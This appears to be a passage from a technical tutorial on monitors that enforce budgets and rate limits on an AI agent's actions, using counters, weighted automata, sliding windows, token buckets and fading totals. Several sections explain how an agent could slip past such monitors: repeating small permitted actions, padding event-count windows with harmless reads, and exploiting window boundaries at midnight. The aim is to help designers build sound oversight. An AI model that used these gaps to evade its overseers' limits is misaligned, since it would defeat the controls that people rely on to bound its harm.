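A designer can also use fewer counters by merging them. In the example with five kinds of permission, suppose the monitor stores only the total number of grants. If the total is at most nine, no kind can have exceeded its limit of nine. If it is 46 or more, at least one kind must have, because five kinds with nine grants each make only 45. A total between 10 and 45 isn't enough to determine whether any kind exceeded its limit, so the company can have somebody review those cases.

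*Approximate counting* uses randomness to save memory. The best-known method is the Morris counter, named after Robert Morris. It stores a number v, which starts at zero, and each event raises v by one with probability 1/2ᵛ. The estimated count is 2ᵛ − 1, which is correct on average after any number of events. For example, the first event always raises v to 1, and the second raises it to 2 with probability 1/2, so the estimate after two events is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and its average is 2. Because v grows only as fast as the logarithm of the count, four bits are enough for estimates up to 32,767.

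Individual estimates are poor, however. After n events the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √(n(n − 1)/2), or about 707 for 1,000 grants. Averaging 100 independent counters reduces it to about 71, but those counters take 400 bits, while an exact count up to 1,000 takes ten. Approximate counting therefore makes no sense for a single budget. It is useful only when a system has to keep an enormous number of separate counts and can tolerate errors in each.

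Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl (2019), in *Monitoring Event Frequencies*, examine such a case, in which a monitor has to find the most common event in a sequence. They prove that giving an exact answer after every step generally requires as many counters as there are event types. For IPv4 internet addresses, that means more than four billion counters. Four are enough if the answer only has to become correct in the long run. Their algorithm keeps two event types, a favourite and a challenger, and counts both over a round of ten events. The more frequent one becomes the favourite, a randomly chosen type becomes the next challenger, and the next round lasts eleven events. The other two counters track the length of the rounds.

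The proof assumes that the events come from a connected Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one and which can get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, past behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour. An agent that collects permissions until it has what it needs and then stops doesn't fit the assumption. Also, knowing the most common type of grant wouldn't show whether some other type had exceeded its limit.

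Even an exact count may support only an approximate conclusion. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses registers to check decision-making software, such as a program that approves bank loans. The monitor can count how often the program grants loans to applicants from two groups, but the bank wants to know the underlying probabilities. After each decision, the monitor gives a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, and the range narrows as more decisions come in. In experiments, each update took less than a millisecond, so this need not slow down the system.

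### Three similar names

Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl point out that "counter machine" refers to machines of quite different power in different works, as do several related terms.

A *counting automaton* usually has counters with fixed maximum values, so it is a compact form of a finite automaton. The five counters that each stop after nine grants are an example. A *counter automaton* usually has counters without a maximum, and its next move can depend on their values, as in the monitor that compares grants with approvals. This makes it more powerful but much harder to analyse. Many questions about such automata are *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case.

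*Quantitative Automata Under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop, 2016) avoids some of this difficulty by using *automata with monitor counters*. These automata can start a counter, change its value and stop it, but the value never affects which transition comes next. For example, an automaton might start a counter whenever the agent logs in, add one for each grant, and stop the counter when the agent logs out. The first three sessions might produce counts of 4, 11 and 7, and a separate function combines the counts from all sessions into one value, such as their maximum.

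The counter in this example can't enforce a limit of ten grants per session, because its value doesn't affect what the automaton does at the eleventh grant. The automaton could enforce the limit by counting the grants in its states, as the automaton for B = 3 does. Otherwise, some other part of the system has to compare the counter with the limit and block the grant.

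## Sums: weighted automata

A counter that adds 1 for each grant treats all grants alike, whatever the agent did earlier, but the harm from an action often depends on earlier actions. Suppose the company's agent copies files to an outside server as part of its work. With ordinary access, each copy exposes little, but once the agent has obtained an administrator's credential, the same command also copies confidential files. The company therefore gives each copy a risk score of 1 before the agent obtains the credential and 5 afterwards. A *weighted automaton*, which is a finite automaton with a number on each transition, can add up scores of this kind.

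### Costs that depend on the state

Three states are enough for this example. The automaton starts in "before", moves to "after" when the agent obtains the credential, and moves to "closed" when the company closes the agent's account.

| State | Copy | Get credential | Close account |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | cost 1, stay | cost 0, go to "after" | cost 0, go to "closed" |
| after | cost 5, stay | cost 0, stay | cost 0, go to "closed" |
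| closed | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The following sequences contain the same five actions in a different order:

- copy, copy, get credential, copy, close account: 1 + 1 + 0 + 5 + 0 = 7
- get credential, copy, copy, copy, close account: 0 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 0 = 15

With a budget of 10, the agent can afford a total of 7 but not 15. The eleven $99 purchases had the same total in any order because each cost depended only on the purchase. Here the cost also depends on the state, so the total after n actions is

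C(n) = c(q₀, a₁) + c(q₁, a₂) + … + c(qₙ₋₁, aₙ),

where q₀ is the start state and qᵢ is the state after i actions. No cost is negative, so every sequence that exceeds the budget still has a bad prefix. But a per-step check can't even work out what a copy costs, because it has only the word "copy" to go on.

An ordinary finite automaton could also enforce a budget of 10, but it would need a state for each combination of "before" or "after" with a total from 0 to 10. That takes about two dozen states, and a budget of 1,000 would take about two thousand. The weighted automaton has three states whatever the budget is, because it keeps the running total outside its states.

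Formally, a weighted automaton has five parts:

- a finite set of states, Q
- a finite alphabet, Σ, which here is the list of possible actions
- a weight for each transition, and a weight for starting or ending in each state
- a rule that combines the weights along a *run*, which is a path through the states that fits the sequence
- a rule that produces one value when several runs fit the same sequence

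In the example, the rule along a run is addition, and the last rule has no effect because every sequence fits at most one run. In *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman give every impossible transition infinite weight, so any run that used one would have an infinite total weight.

### The largest step and the total

An automaton with the same states and weights can return the largest weight along the run instead of the sum. The sequences with totals of 7 and 15 both have a largest weight of 5. The largest weight is at most L exactly when every step's weight is at most L, so requiring this is the same as setting a per-step limit of L.

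A per-step limit and a budget can therefore use the same machine, with different rules for combining weights. For the company's purchases, the machine needs only one state, with a loop for each item, weighted by its price. The limit on single purchases requires the maximum weight to be at most $100, and the budget requires the sum of the weights to be at most $1,000.

Sequences with equal maxima can have very different sums. If the agent gets the credential and copies one file, the maximum and the sum are both 5. If it copies 200 files instead, the maximum is still 5, but the sum is 1,000. No choice of L can allow one of these sequences and block the other.

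The maximum is also much easier to track than the sum. It is always one of the numbers on the transitions, here 0, 1 or 5, so a finite automaton can store it, whereas a sum can take infinitely many values. Even a limit on single steps takes a little memory in the file-copying example, because the check would have to store whether the agent has the credential.

Boker, in *Quantitative vs. Weighted Automata*, calls the rule for combining weights along a run a *value function*. His list includes Sum, Sup (the largest weight, or the least upper bound if the run is infinite), averages, and discounted sums, in which later weights count for less. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *QuAK*, present what they describe as the first tool for analysing automata with value functions, which can also monitor a running system. The types they list include Sup and long-run averages but not Sum. Going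 by that list, the company could use the tool to analyse its per-step limit but not its budget.

### Logs that fit several histories

The company might not know everything the agent did. Suppose its log records copies and account closures but not credentials, which an outside firm issues. The log "copy, copy, copy" is then consistent with four histories.

| When the agent obtained the credential | Total cost |
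|---|---|
| before the first copy | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| between the first and second copies | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| between the second and third copies | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |
| after the third copy, or never | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

A *nondeterministic* automaton can represent all the possible histories. When it reads "copy" in the state "before", it can either stay there with weight 1 or move to "after" with weight 5. Moving to "after" means that the agent obtained the credential since the last log entry. The automaton follows both transitions rather than choosing one at random, so it has several runs on the same log, and each run represents one possible history.

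The automaton uses the last part of the definition to turn the totals 15, 11, 7 and 3 into one value. Taking the minimum gives 3, the total if the agent followed the history with the least harm, and taking the maximum gives 15, the total if it followed the one with the most. With a budget of 10, a monitor that uses the minimum raises no alarm, although the agent may have exceeded the budget, while a monitor that uses the maximum raises one, although the agent may have stayed within it.

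The company can also compute both the maximum and the minimum. The agent certainly kept to the budget if the maximum is within it, and certainly exceeded it if the minimum is over it. For three copies neither is true, so somebody would have to ask the outside firm when it issued the credential.

Droste and Kuske, in *Weighted automata*, generalize these rules by letting the weights come from any *semiring*, a set of values with two operations that obey some of the familiar laws of addition and multiplication. The automaton "multiplies" the weights along each run and "adds" the results of all runs. In the *min-plus semiring*, also called the tropical semiring, "multiplying" means ordinary addition and "adding" means taking the minimum. The max-plus semiring takes the maximum instead, and Droste and Kuske describe the value of a sequence of actions in this case as the largest amount of resources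 it might need.

Nondeterminism can be useful even when the log is complete. One of Droste and Kuske's examples is a two-state automaton that finds the largest lead that one letter ever has over another. It can check the company's rule that grants must never exceed approvals:

1. In the first state, each grant adds 1 and each approval subtracts 1.
2. At any grant, the automaton may add the 1 and move to the second state, where every action weighs 0. The total then stays fixed.
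3. The automaton has one such run for each grant in the log, and it takes the maximum.

For the log "approval, grant, grant, approval", the final difference is zero. But the run that moves to the second state at the second grant has a total of 1, so the maximum is 1 and the agent broke the rule. The same method gives the highest total the company's bill reached, even if refunds later lowered it.

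### One total for each state

If the agent could obtain or lose the credential between any two log entries, a log with 50 copies would fit 2⁵⁰ histories, more than a quadrillion. Instead of listing them all, the monitor can store a vector with one number for each state. That number is the lowest total of any history that ends in that state if the monitor uses the minimum, and the highest if it uses the maximum.

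Let E(q) be the number stored for state q. When the next action a arrives, the new number for each state q′ is

E′(q′) = the minimum over all states q of [E(q) + w(q, a, q′)],

where w(q, a, q′) is the weight of the transition from q to q′ on action a. For the dearest history, the monitor replaces the minimum with the maximum and ignores impossible transitions.

For example, after two copies the dearest history without the credential costs 2, and the dearest history with it costs 10. The log then records a third copy:

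- An agent that still lacks the credential lacked it before as well, so the new total for "before" is 2 + 1 = 3.
- An agent that has the credential either just obtained it, which gives 2 + 5 = 7, or had it already, which gives 10 + 5 = 15. The new total for "after" is the larger of these, 15.
- No copy leads to "closed", so that entry remains impossible.

The whole calculation looks like this, with a dash for an impossible state.

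| Log entry | Cheapest: before, after, closed | Dearest: before, after, closed |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, –, – | 0, –, – |
| copy | 1, 5, – | 1, 5, – |
| copy | 2, 6, – | 2, 10, – |
| copy | 3, 7, – | 3, 15, – |
| close account | –, –, 3 | –, –, 15 |

The monitor can forget the other histories because any two histories that end in the same state have the same possible continuations at the same costs. If one is cheaper now, it will still be cheaper after any continuation. In the language of semirings, this is the distributive law, which for the minimum is

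min(x, y) + z = min(x + z, y + z).

Almagor and colleagues call this method the weighted subset construction. An automaton with three states takes at most nine additions per log entry, and one with 100 states takes at most 10,000. The work per entry doesn't grow as the log gets longer, except that the totals gradually gain digits. To block an action instead of just reporting it, the monitor can compute the new vector first and refuse the action if the result is above the budget.

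More informative log entries keep the range narrower. Suppose that, after the three copies, the log shows that the agent read the payroll file, which adds nothing to the total but requires the credential. The agent can then no longer be in the state "before". The lowest possible total is 3, if the agent obtained the credential just before reading the file, and the highest is 15. Each later copy adds 5 to both totals, so they stay 12 apart, whereas each copy before the read increased the difference by 4.

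### Checking all sequences in advance

The vector gives the value of one log. Before starting the agent, the company may also want to answer questions about all possible logs, such as whether some sequence of permitted actions would exceed the budget. A monitor doesn't need the answers, but a designer can use them to check whether the rules make sense.

The company wants to know whether any history can exceed B, which means checking whether the weights along some path from the start add up to more than B. If the agent can reach a cycle with a positive total weight, it can repeat the cycle until the total exceeds any budget. The file-copying automaton has two such cycles, the copy loops with weights 1 and 5. This is the argument from repetition again, except that the cycle may now contain several steps, only one of which has a nonzero weight.

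If every cycle has a total of zero or less, removing the cycles from a route never makes it shorter, so the longest route is one that visits no state twice. Changing the sign of every weight turns a longest route into a shortest one. Almagor and colleagues show that standard shortest-path algorithms solve the resulting problem in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the automaton's size. This method also works with refunds and other negative costs.

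Suppose the company removes the copy loops and permits at most three copies before the credential and two after it. The longest route costs 3 + 10 = 13, so the agent can still exceed a budget of 10. If only one copy is allowed after the credential, the longest route costs 8, and the company can enforce the copy limits without tracking the total. A later paper on QuAK, *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Mazzocchi, 2025), calls the highest value an automaton can reach its *top value*. The improved tool can also return a sequence that demonstrates the result, which would show a designer what to change.

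Using the minimum raises the harder question of whether every log has at least one history within the budget. If so, a monitor that uses the lowest total among a log's histories will never raise an alarm, whatever the agent does, and the company would want to know this before relying on it. In the file-copying example, the monitor can raise an alarm, because every history of eleven copies totals at least 11. For a complicated automaton, the answer is harder to find. Showing that an alarm is possible requires a single log whose histories *all* exceed the budget, so examining one path at a time isn't enough.

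If all weights are non-negative whole numbers, an algorithm can always find the answer. A total above B can never fall back to B or below, so the algorithm can treat all totals above B as equal, as a saturating counter does. With a budget of 10, each entry of the vector is a number from 0 to 10, "more than 10" or "impossible". That makes 13 possibilities for each state and 13³ = 2,197 vectors for three states. The algorithm can search all the vectors that logs can produce.

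With 20 states there are about 2 × 10²² vectors, so an exhaustive search is impractical. Almagor and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but all known algorithms may take exponentially long in the worst case. *Up-To Techniques for Weighted Systems* (Bonchi, König and Küpper, 2017) presents an algorithm that generates vectors only as needed and skips those that earlier vectors already cover. This can help with some automata, but the worst case is still exponential.

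### Why negative costs matter

With negative weights, treating all totals above B as equal no longer works. A history that has reached 1,000 may fall back to 5 after enough refunds, so its exact total still matters. The problem becomes undecidable, so no other method can solve it in every case either. This follows from Daniel Krob's work from the 1990s. His proof is algebraic and starts from the problem of solving equations in whole numbers. Almagor and colleagues give a more direct proof that needs only the weights −1, 0 and 1.

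Their proof uses simple programs with two counters, x and y. Such a program can raise or lower a counter by one, and it can jump to different commands depending on whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will eventually stop with both counters at zero. The proof turns this question into one about a weighted automaton:

1. Each log is a claimed record of the commands that the program carried out. The record may be false.
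2. The automaton has several runs on each log, and each run checks for one kind of error. For example, one run checks that each command may follow the command before it.
3. Another run has a total of 1 − x. Whenever the record implies that x is zero, the run splits, and one branch keeps its total from then on. If x really is zero, this total is 1. If x is larger, the total is 0 or less.
4. A further run has a total of 1 + x. Whenever the record implies that x is positive, one branch subtracts 1 and then keeps its total, which is x. This is at least 1 if the record is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two similar runs check y.
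5. The value of the log is the minimum over all runs, so a single error anywhere brings it down to 0 or less. It is 1 only if the record is correct and ends with the program stopping with both counters at zero.

An algorithm that could decide whether all logs have a value below 1 could therefore also decide whether the program stops in this way, which no algorithm can do. The proof depends on negative weights because a run that tracks x by keeping its total at 1 − x must lower that total whenever x rises.

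Restricting the automata further doesn't help much. *Comparison of max-plus automata and joint spectral radius of tropical matrices* (2016) shows that a mirror-image problem for the maximum is undecidable even with two kinds of action and only the weights −1 and 1. It is also undecidable for automata limited to 553 states, with six kinds of action and unrestricted whole-number weights. Limiting both the states and the weights would make the problem decidable, but only because finitely many automata would then remain.

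Comparing two automata can be undecidable even without negative weights, as Almagor and colleagues show by adding 1 to every weight. This raises the value of each log by its length and turns the weights −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 1 and 2. With weights of 0, 1 and 2, for instance, no algorithm can always determine whether every log has a history whose weights average at most 1 per entry. An algorithm can always determine whether every log has a history whose weights total at most a fixed number, such as 1,000, though the search may take a very long time.

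This table gives Almagor and colleagues' main results in terms of budgets. "Fast" means polynomial time, and "slow" means PSPACE-complete. NP-complete problems also have no known fast algorithm, but a correct "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

| Question | One history per log | Several histories, no negative costs | Several histories, negative costs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
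| Can any history cost more than B? | fast | fast | fast |
| Does every log have a history within B? | fast | slow | undecidable |
| Does the cheapest history of some log cost exactly B? | NP-complete | slow | undecidable |
| Is there any budget at all that the cheapest history of every log stays within? | fast | slow | undecidable |

The first column applies to a company with a complete log, and three of the four questions there are easy. The hard one is whether some sequence spends exactly $1,000, which is as hard as the subset-sum problem of choosing items from a price list that add up to a given amount.

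*The Big-O Problem for Max-Plus Automata is Decidable (PSPACE-Complete)* (2023) proves that an algorithm can compare two automata if the company accepts answers that ignore constant factors. For exact comparisons, *Two-State Max-Plus Comparison Is Decidable* (2026), a preprint from September, claims an algorithm that works when the automaton that is supposed to give the larger values has at most two states. According to its disclosure, OpenAI's models contributed materially to finding the theorem and drafting the proof, and the accompanying code doesn't independently establish the result. Other mathematicians need to check the claim before anyone relies on it.

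Despite these results, a monitor can compute the exact value of any particular log. Even for the automata in the undecidability proof, the vector update does this with a few additions per entry. The questions that no algorithm can answer are about infinitely many logs at once.

### When one total is enough

The vector needs a number for every state the agent might be in. A *deterministic* automaton, in which each log fits at most one run, needs only its current state and a single total. An ordinary nondeterministic finite automaton can always be converted into an equivalent deterministic one, but some weighted automata can't.

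The standard counterexample uses two letters, a and b, to represent the agent's actions. One of two price lists applies, but the company doesn't know which. On list A, each a costs 1 and each b is free. On list B, the reverse is true. The lower total is therefore the smaller of the two letter counts. After 1,000 a's, the totals are 1,000 on list A and 0 on list B. If 1,001 b's follow, list A becomes the cheaper one. The monitor must therefore remember that list A's total was 1,000 higher before the b's. This gap can be any size in a longer log, so finitely many states and a single total can't store every possible gap.

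An automaton has a deterministic equivalent exactly when there is a fixed limit on how far a history's total can be above the lowest and still become the lowest later. In the file-copying example, the lowest total with the credential is always 4 more than the lowest total without it, as in the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. A monitor for the lowest total can therefore store the smaller of the two and add 4 to get the other.

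Mehryar Mohri asked in the 1990s whether an algorithm can always tell if a weighted automaton has a deterministic equivalent. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) proved that one can, in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*. Their algorithm runs two searches side by side. One tries every deterministic automaton in turn, and the other looks for evidence that the gaps have no limit. One of the searches must eventually succeed, but the proof gave no bound on how long this takes.

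In *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (2026), the same researchers, Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, have since shown how to calculate a number such that any larger gap proves that no deterministic equivalent exists. An algorithm then only has to check whether a gap of that size can occur. Its running time is *primitive recursive*, which means that the calculation can be done using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. Primitive recursive functions can still grow extremely fast, so the result is a theoretical advance and not yet a practical tool.

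The problem is much easier when every log fits at most one complete run, even if the automaton has to guess along the way. An algorithm can then solve it in time proportional to the square of the automaton's size, according to *Fine-Grained Complexity of Ambiguity Problems on Automata and Directed Graphs* (2025).

A designer who needs more than one total may still want to store as few as possible. Almagor and Sheinvald (2025), in *Unambiguisability and Register Minimisation of Min-Plus Models*, study deterministic machines that store several totals in registers. They show that the number of registers corresponds to the largest number of states that an equivalent weighted automaton could be in at the same time. The file-copying monitor has three states but never needs more than two totals, because once the account is closed, "before" and "after" are impossible. However, no algorithm can determine,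 for every machine with seven registers, whether an equivalent machine could use fewer.

If the log has only one kind of entry, an algorithm can always decide whether fewer registers would do, and it is much easier to decide whether a deterministic equivalent exists. For example, the company's network might show only that the agent has sent another encrypted request, so the log is just the number of requests, n. Suppose the agent is following one of two routines. The first adds 2 to the total per request, and the second adds 10 at the start and 1 per request after that. The lowest possible total is the smaller of 2n and 10 + n. The two are equal at ten requests, and the second routine's total is lower after that.

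*Representing One Letter Weighted Automata over the Tropical Semiring* (Almagor, Jecker and colleagues, 2026) shows that every one-letter automaton has this simple form. If the automaton has k states, its value is the minimum of the values of at most k deterministic automata, each with at most 2k² + k states, and an algorithm can find them in polynomial time. A three-state automaton needs at most three deterministic automata with at most 21 states each. This works because a long, low-weight run has to repeat some cycle many times, and its total weight is lowest when it repeats the cycle with the lowest average weight per step among those it can use.

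They also prove that two problems are coNP-complete: deciding whether a one-letter automaton has a deterministic equivalent, and deciding whether it has an equivalent with fewer registers. No fast algorithm is known for such problems, but when the answer is "no", there is always a proof that a computer can check quickly.

### "Weighted" and "quantitative"

Researchers use the terms *weighted automaton* and *quantitative automaton* inconsistently, and Boker proposes a way to distinguish them. Both have weights on their transitions and a rule for combining those weights along a run. They differ in how they handle a sequence that has several runs.

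A quantitative automaton always gives a sequence the best value among its runs, usually the highest. Its weights must therefore be real numbers, which can be ordered, but the rule for combining them along a run can be almost anything, including an average. A weighted automaton can combine the values of its runs with other operations, such as addition. Droste and Kuske give an example in which every transition has weight 1. The automaton multiplies the weights along each run and adds the results over all runs, which gives the number of runs that fit the sequence.

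Marcel-Paul Schützenberger introduced weighted automata in 1961, and quantitative automata in Boker's sense date from 2008. Quantitative automata suit games in which one player tries to raise a value and the other to lower it, while weighted automata have closer links to algebra. An automaton that adds weights along a run and takes the maximum over runs, such as the file-copying automaton, belongs to both families.

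Boker also separates both families from counter automata, because a weight, like the value of a monitor counter, never allows or forbids a transition.

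## Rates: averages, time windows and fading totals

The company's budget limits the agent's total spending, however long the agent takes to spend it. The limit of five access rights a day exists because a security officer can review five new rights in a day but not fifty, so the harm depends on how quickly the agent collects them. A rule about speed can take several forms, and some are much easier to monitor than others. Some, such as limits on a long-run average, have no bad prefixes.

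### Limits that finitely many steps can break

Boker and colleagues explain this difference with an imaginary monitor that tracks all the values the property could still take after each action. The monitor can reject the claim "the value is at most v" once the lowest of these values is above v. An upper limit on cost is such a claim, so in their terms it is a matter of "co-safety".

Suppose each of the agent's actions costs between $0 and $100, and the agent never stops. The following values are still possible after n actions.

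| Value of the whole sequence | What is still possible after n actions | Can finitely many actions disprove "at most v"? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | anything from the total so far upwards | yes, whenever the claim is false |
| Largest single cost | anything from the largest cost so far to $100 | yes, whenever the claim is false |
| Long-run average | anything from $0 to $100 | never, for any v in that range |
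| Discounted sum with factor 0.9 | a range $1,000 × 0.9ⁿ wide | yes, whenever the claim is false |

The total and the largest cost never fall, so a monitor can report a violation as soon as either exceeds v. The company can choose any number that a monitor can calculate from the actions so far and require it to stay within a limit at every moment. The theorem by Boker and colleagues about values computed for each prefix shows that every violation of such a rule has a bad prefix.

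A *discounted sum* multiplies each cost by a power of a factor λ between 0 and 1:

D = c₁ + λc₂ + λ²c₃ + …

With λ = 0.9 and costs of at most $100, the actions after the first 50 can add at most $5.15 to the sum, and those after the first 100 less than three cents. The monitor can therefore get within any chosen margin of the final value and can calculate in advance how many steps this takes. Boker and colleagues call a property with this feature *discounting*. They prove that, for values on a single ordered scale such as dollars, the discounting properties are exactly those that are both safe and co-safe, so a monitor can disprove both false upper limits and false lower limits.

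Discounted sums are a poor measure of most harms because late harms hardly count. An agent that does nothing for 50 actions and then spends $100 on every action forever has a discounted sum of only $5.15, even though it would empty the company's bank account.

### Refunds and final totals

Refunds can lower the total, so a limit that must hold at every moment differs from a limit on the final total. To check the first kind, the monitor tracks the highest total so far, which refunds can't reduce.

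If only the final bill matters, the monitor needs to track the lowest final total still possible. Suppose the agent has spent $1,500 and can still return $600 worth of purchases. The final total could be as low as $900, so the agent hasn't yet broken the rule. If the return period then expires on $150 worth of machines, the lowest possible total rises to $1,050, and the agent has broken the rule without buying anything more. If vendors accept returns at full price indefinitely, no amount of spending proves a violation.

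An agent that never stops may not have a final total. If it buys a $99 machine every month and returns it two weeks later, its total alternates between $99 and $0. The company could apply its limit to the highest level that the total keeps returning to, or to the lowest, but nobody could disprove a claim about either one from a finite log. Requiring the total to stay within the limit at every moment avoids this problem.

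### Long-run averages

The beginning of a sequence has no effect on its long-run average. If the company replaced the first million days of an endless record, the average would stay the same.

Calculating the average so far takes only a sum and a count, as Ferrère and colleagues note in their work on event frequencies. In a connected Markov chain, the share of time spent in each state converges with probability 1 to one divided by the average number of steps between visits to that state. For example, an agent that buys something every four days on average would buy on a quarter of all days. But the company can't assume that its agent behaves like such a chain.

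Without such an assumption, the average may never settle. Suppose the agent spends $100 on day 1, nothing until day 10, $100 a day until day 100, nothing until day 1,000, and so on. Its average is $91 a day on day 100 and about $9 on day 1,000, and it keeps swinging roughly between the two. The company's limit of $50 a day then has no clear meaning. Researchers therefore define two long-run averages, the lowest level the running average keeps returning to and the highest. Boker and colleagues use the lower one for their example of average response time. The higher one is the cautious choice for a limit on harm.

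A long-run average can also be zero while the total grows without limit. In a proof, Boker and colleagues mention a run with a cost of 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and none elsewhere. If the agent buys a $99 machine on each of those days, the eleventh purchase comes on day 1,024 and breaks the $1,000 budget. By then the average is about $1.06 a day, and it tends to zero as the gaps lengthen.

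The company could require the average so far to be at most $50 at the end of every day, so total spending after n days must be at most $50 × n. Violations of this rule do have bad prefixes, but the rule is too strict at first and too lax later. The agent can't buy a $99 machine on the first day, yet after 100 idle days it can spend $5,000 at once. In practice, companies use rules that limit how much unused allowance the agent can save up.

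### Fixed and sliding windows

The simplest such rule is a *fixed window*, as in "at most five grants per calendar day". The monitor stores the current date and a count of grants, which it resets to zero at midnight. In *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing*, Hallé (2017) calls consecutive windows that don't overlap "hopping" windows.

The agent can receive five rights at 11:59 p.m. and five more at 12:01 a.m., which is twice the daily limit in two minutes, yet neither day's count exceeds five. The cash-reporting rule has the same gap because its total restarts every business day. The excess is no larger over longer periods. A 30-day period that starts at noon overlaps 31 calendar days, so the agent can receive at most 155 rights in it instead of 150. Fixed windows are fairly accurate over periods much longer than the window and least accurate over short ones.

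A *sliding window* moves with the clock, so the rule becomes "at most five grants in any 24 hours". The monitor must store the times of the last five grants, and it refuses a new request if the oldest of them is less than 24 hours old. For a spending limit, it must store the time and price of every purchase in the window so that it can subtract each price when the purchase drops out.

Five times are easy to store. If the company instead allows a million requests to a database in any 24 hours, an exact monitor may need a million times. Mayur Datar and colleagues (2002), in *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows*, found a way to use far less memory by storing groups of events. A simple version works as follows:

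1. Each new event starts as a group of its own. For each group, the monitor stores the number of events and the time of the latest one.
2. Group sizes are powers of two. Whenever there are three groups of the same size, the monitor merges the two oldest into one group of twice the size.
3. The monitor deletes a group once its latest event has left the window.

After seven events, the groups contain 4, 2 and 1 events, with the oldest events in the largest group. As events in the group of four leave the window, the monitor can't determine how many have left. While the latest of them is still inside, the true count is between four and seven. A cautious monitor uses seven, so it may raise false alarms but won't miss a violation.

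Only the oldest group can cause an error, because every other group lies entirely inside the window. If the oldest group contains 2ʲ events, there is at least one group of every smaller size, and these add up to at least 2ʲ − 1 events, so the cautious count is always less than twice the true one. The monitor can reduce this error by keeping more groups of each size before merging any. With at least ten groups of each smaller size, the cautious count is less than 10% too high, and fewer than 200 groups are enough for a million events. Datar and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve the same accuracy with substantially less memory.

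Hallé notes that the width of a window can be a number of events instead of a length of time. This is risky when the agent decides how many events there are. For example, a rule might allow at most five grants in any 100 actions. The agent could comply by reading 95 files after every five grants, and at one action a second it would still gain 4,320 rights a day.

### Token buckets

A *token bucket* needs less memory than a sliding window and has no boundary at midnight. It has two settings, a size b and a refill rate r:

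1. The bucket starts with b tokens.
2. At each request, the monitor first adds r tokens for every hour since the previous request, but never fills the bucket above b.
3. An action with cost c uses up c tokens. If the bucket contains fewer than c, the monitor refuses the action.

The monitor has to store only the number of tokens and the time of the last request. To see how much it can let through in t hours, note that the bucket contains at most b tokens at the start of the period and gains at most r × t during it. The agent can't use any other tokens, so the total cost of its actions in that period is at most

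b + rt.

Suppose the company sets r = 1 for grants and chooses b = 10 so that the agent can start a new project without delay. An agent that uses every token can receive ten rights at once, 34 in a day and 730 in 30 days (720 hours). Someone who looks only at the bucket size could easily miss this. To allow at most 150 rights in 30 days with the same bucket size, the company would have to add one token about every five hours and nine minutes. Even then, the agent could collect about 1,700 rights in a year.

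The refill rate therefore matters most over long periods. With r = 0, the bucket is a budget of b, like the prepaid card with $1,000 on it. At the other extreme, the bucket starts empty, gains $50 a day and has no maximum size, so the average so far must never exceed $50 a day.

The following table compares rules that all sound like "five a day" with a budget of 150.

| Rule | Stored by the monitor | Most in two minutes | Most in 24 hours | Most in 30 days | Most in 365 days |
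|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five per calendar day | date and count | 10 | 10 | 155 | 1,830 |
| Five in any 24 hours | last five times | 5 | 5 | 150 | 1,825 |
| Bucket of five, refilled at five a day | tokens and one time | 5 | 10 | 155 | 1,830 |
| Budget of 150 in total | count | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The choice among the first three rules matters over a day or less, but hardly over a year. A company that cares about both speed and the total can use both a bucket and a budget, which takes only one more number.

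### Fading totals

Another common way to measure recent activity is a total that shrinks a little at every step before the monitor adds the new cost:

s ← γs + c,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 still counts for 0.9 after one step and for about 0.35 after ten. The monitor stores a single number, and an old cost fades out gradually instead of disappearing at the edge of a window. Fading totals look like discounted sums, but the weights run the other way. In a discounted sum the earliest costs count most, and in a fading total the latest do.

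Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when s is above 10, and the agent adds the same cost c at every step. After n steps,

s = c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so s approaches c/(1 − γ), which is 10c when γ is 0.9.

| Cost at every step | Value that s approaches | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | never |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | never |
| 1.01 | 10.1 | step 44 |
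| 2 | 20 | step 7 |

An agent that adds 0.99 at every step never triggers the alarm. After 10,000 steps the monitor shows 9.9, but the true total is 9,900 and keeps growing without limit.

The costs don't have to be equal for this to happen. If s is at most 10 and the next cost is at most 1, the new value is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. So the monitor never raises an alarm on a sequence that a per-step limit of 1 allows. It also passes some sequences that the per-step limit blocks, such as a single cost of 10 after a long rest. Although the monitor has memory, an agent can defeat it the same way it defeats a per-step limit, by repeating a small permitted action.

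The fading total does restrict the speed at which costs build up. Each cost is the new value of s minus 0.9 times the old one. Adding up all the costs therefore gives the latest value of s plus a tenth of each earlier value. If s never exceeds 10, the true total after n steps is at most

10 + (n − 1).

This is almost the same limit as that of a token bucket of size 10 that refills by one per step. At one step an hour, the agent can reach at most 729 in 30 days, compared with 730 for the bucket.

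A slower fade lowers the rate the agent can sustain without setting off the alarm, but doesn't reduce it to zero. With γ = 0.99 and the same alarm level, the agent can add 0.1 at every step forever. Only γ = 1 reduces that rate to zero, and then s is just the ordinary total.

It also matters whether the total fades with each action or with time. If it fades with each action, ten actions that add nothing to it reduce it to about 35% of its value, so the agent can read a few files and start again. If it fades with time, the agent has to wait. The wait may be short, as *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves in a related result on the decaying risk scores of AI agents.

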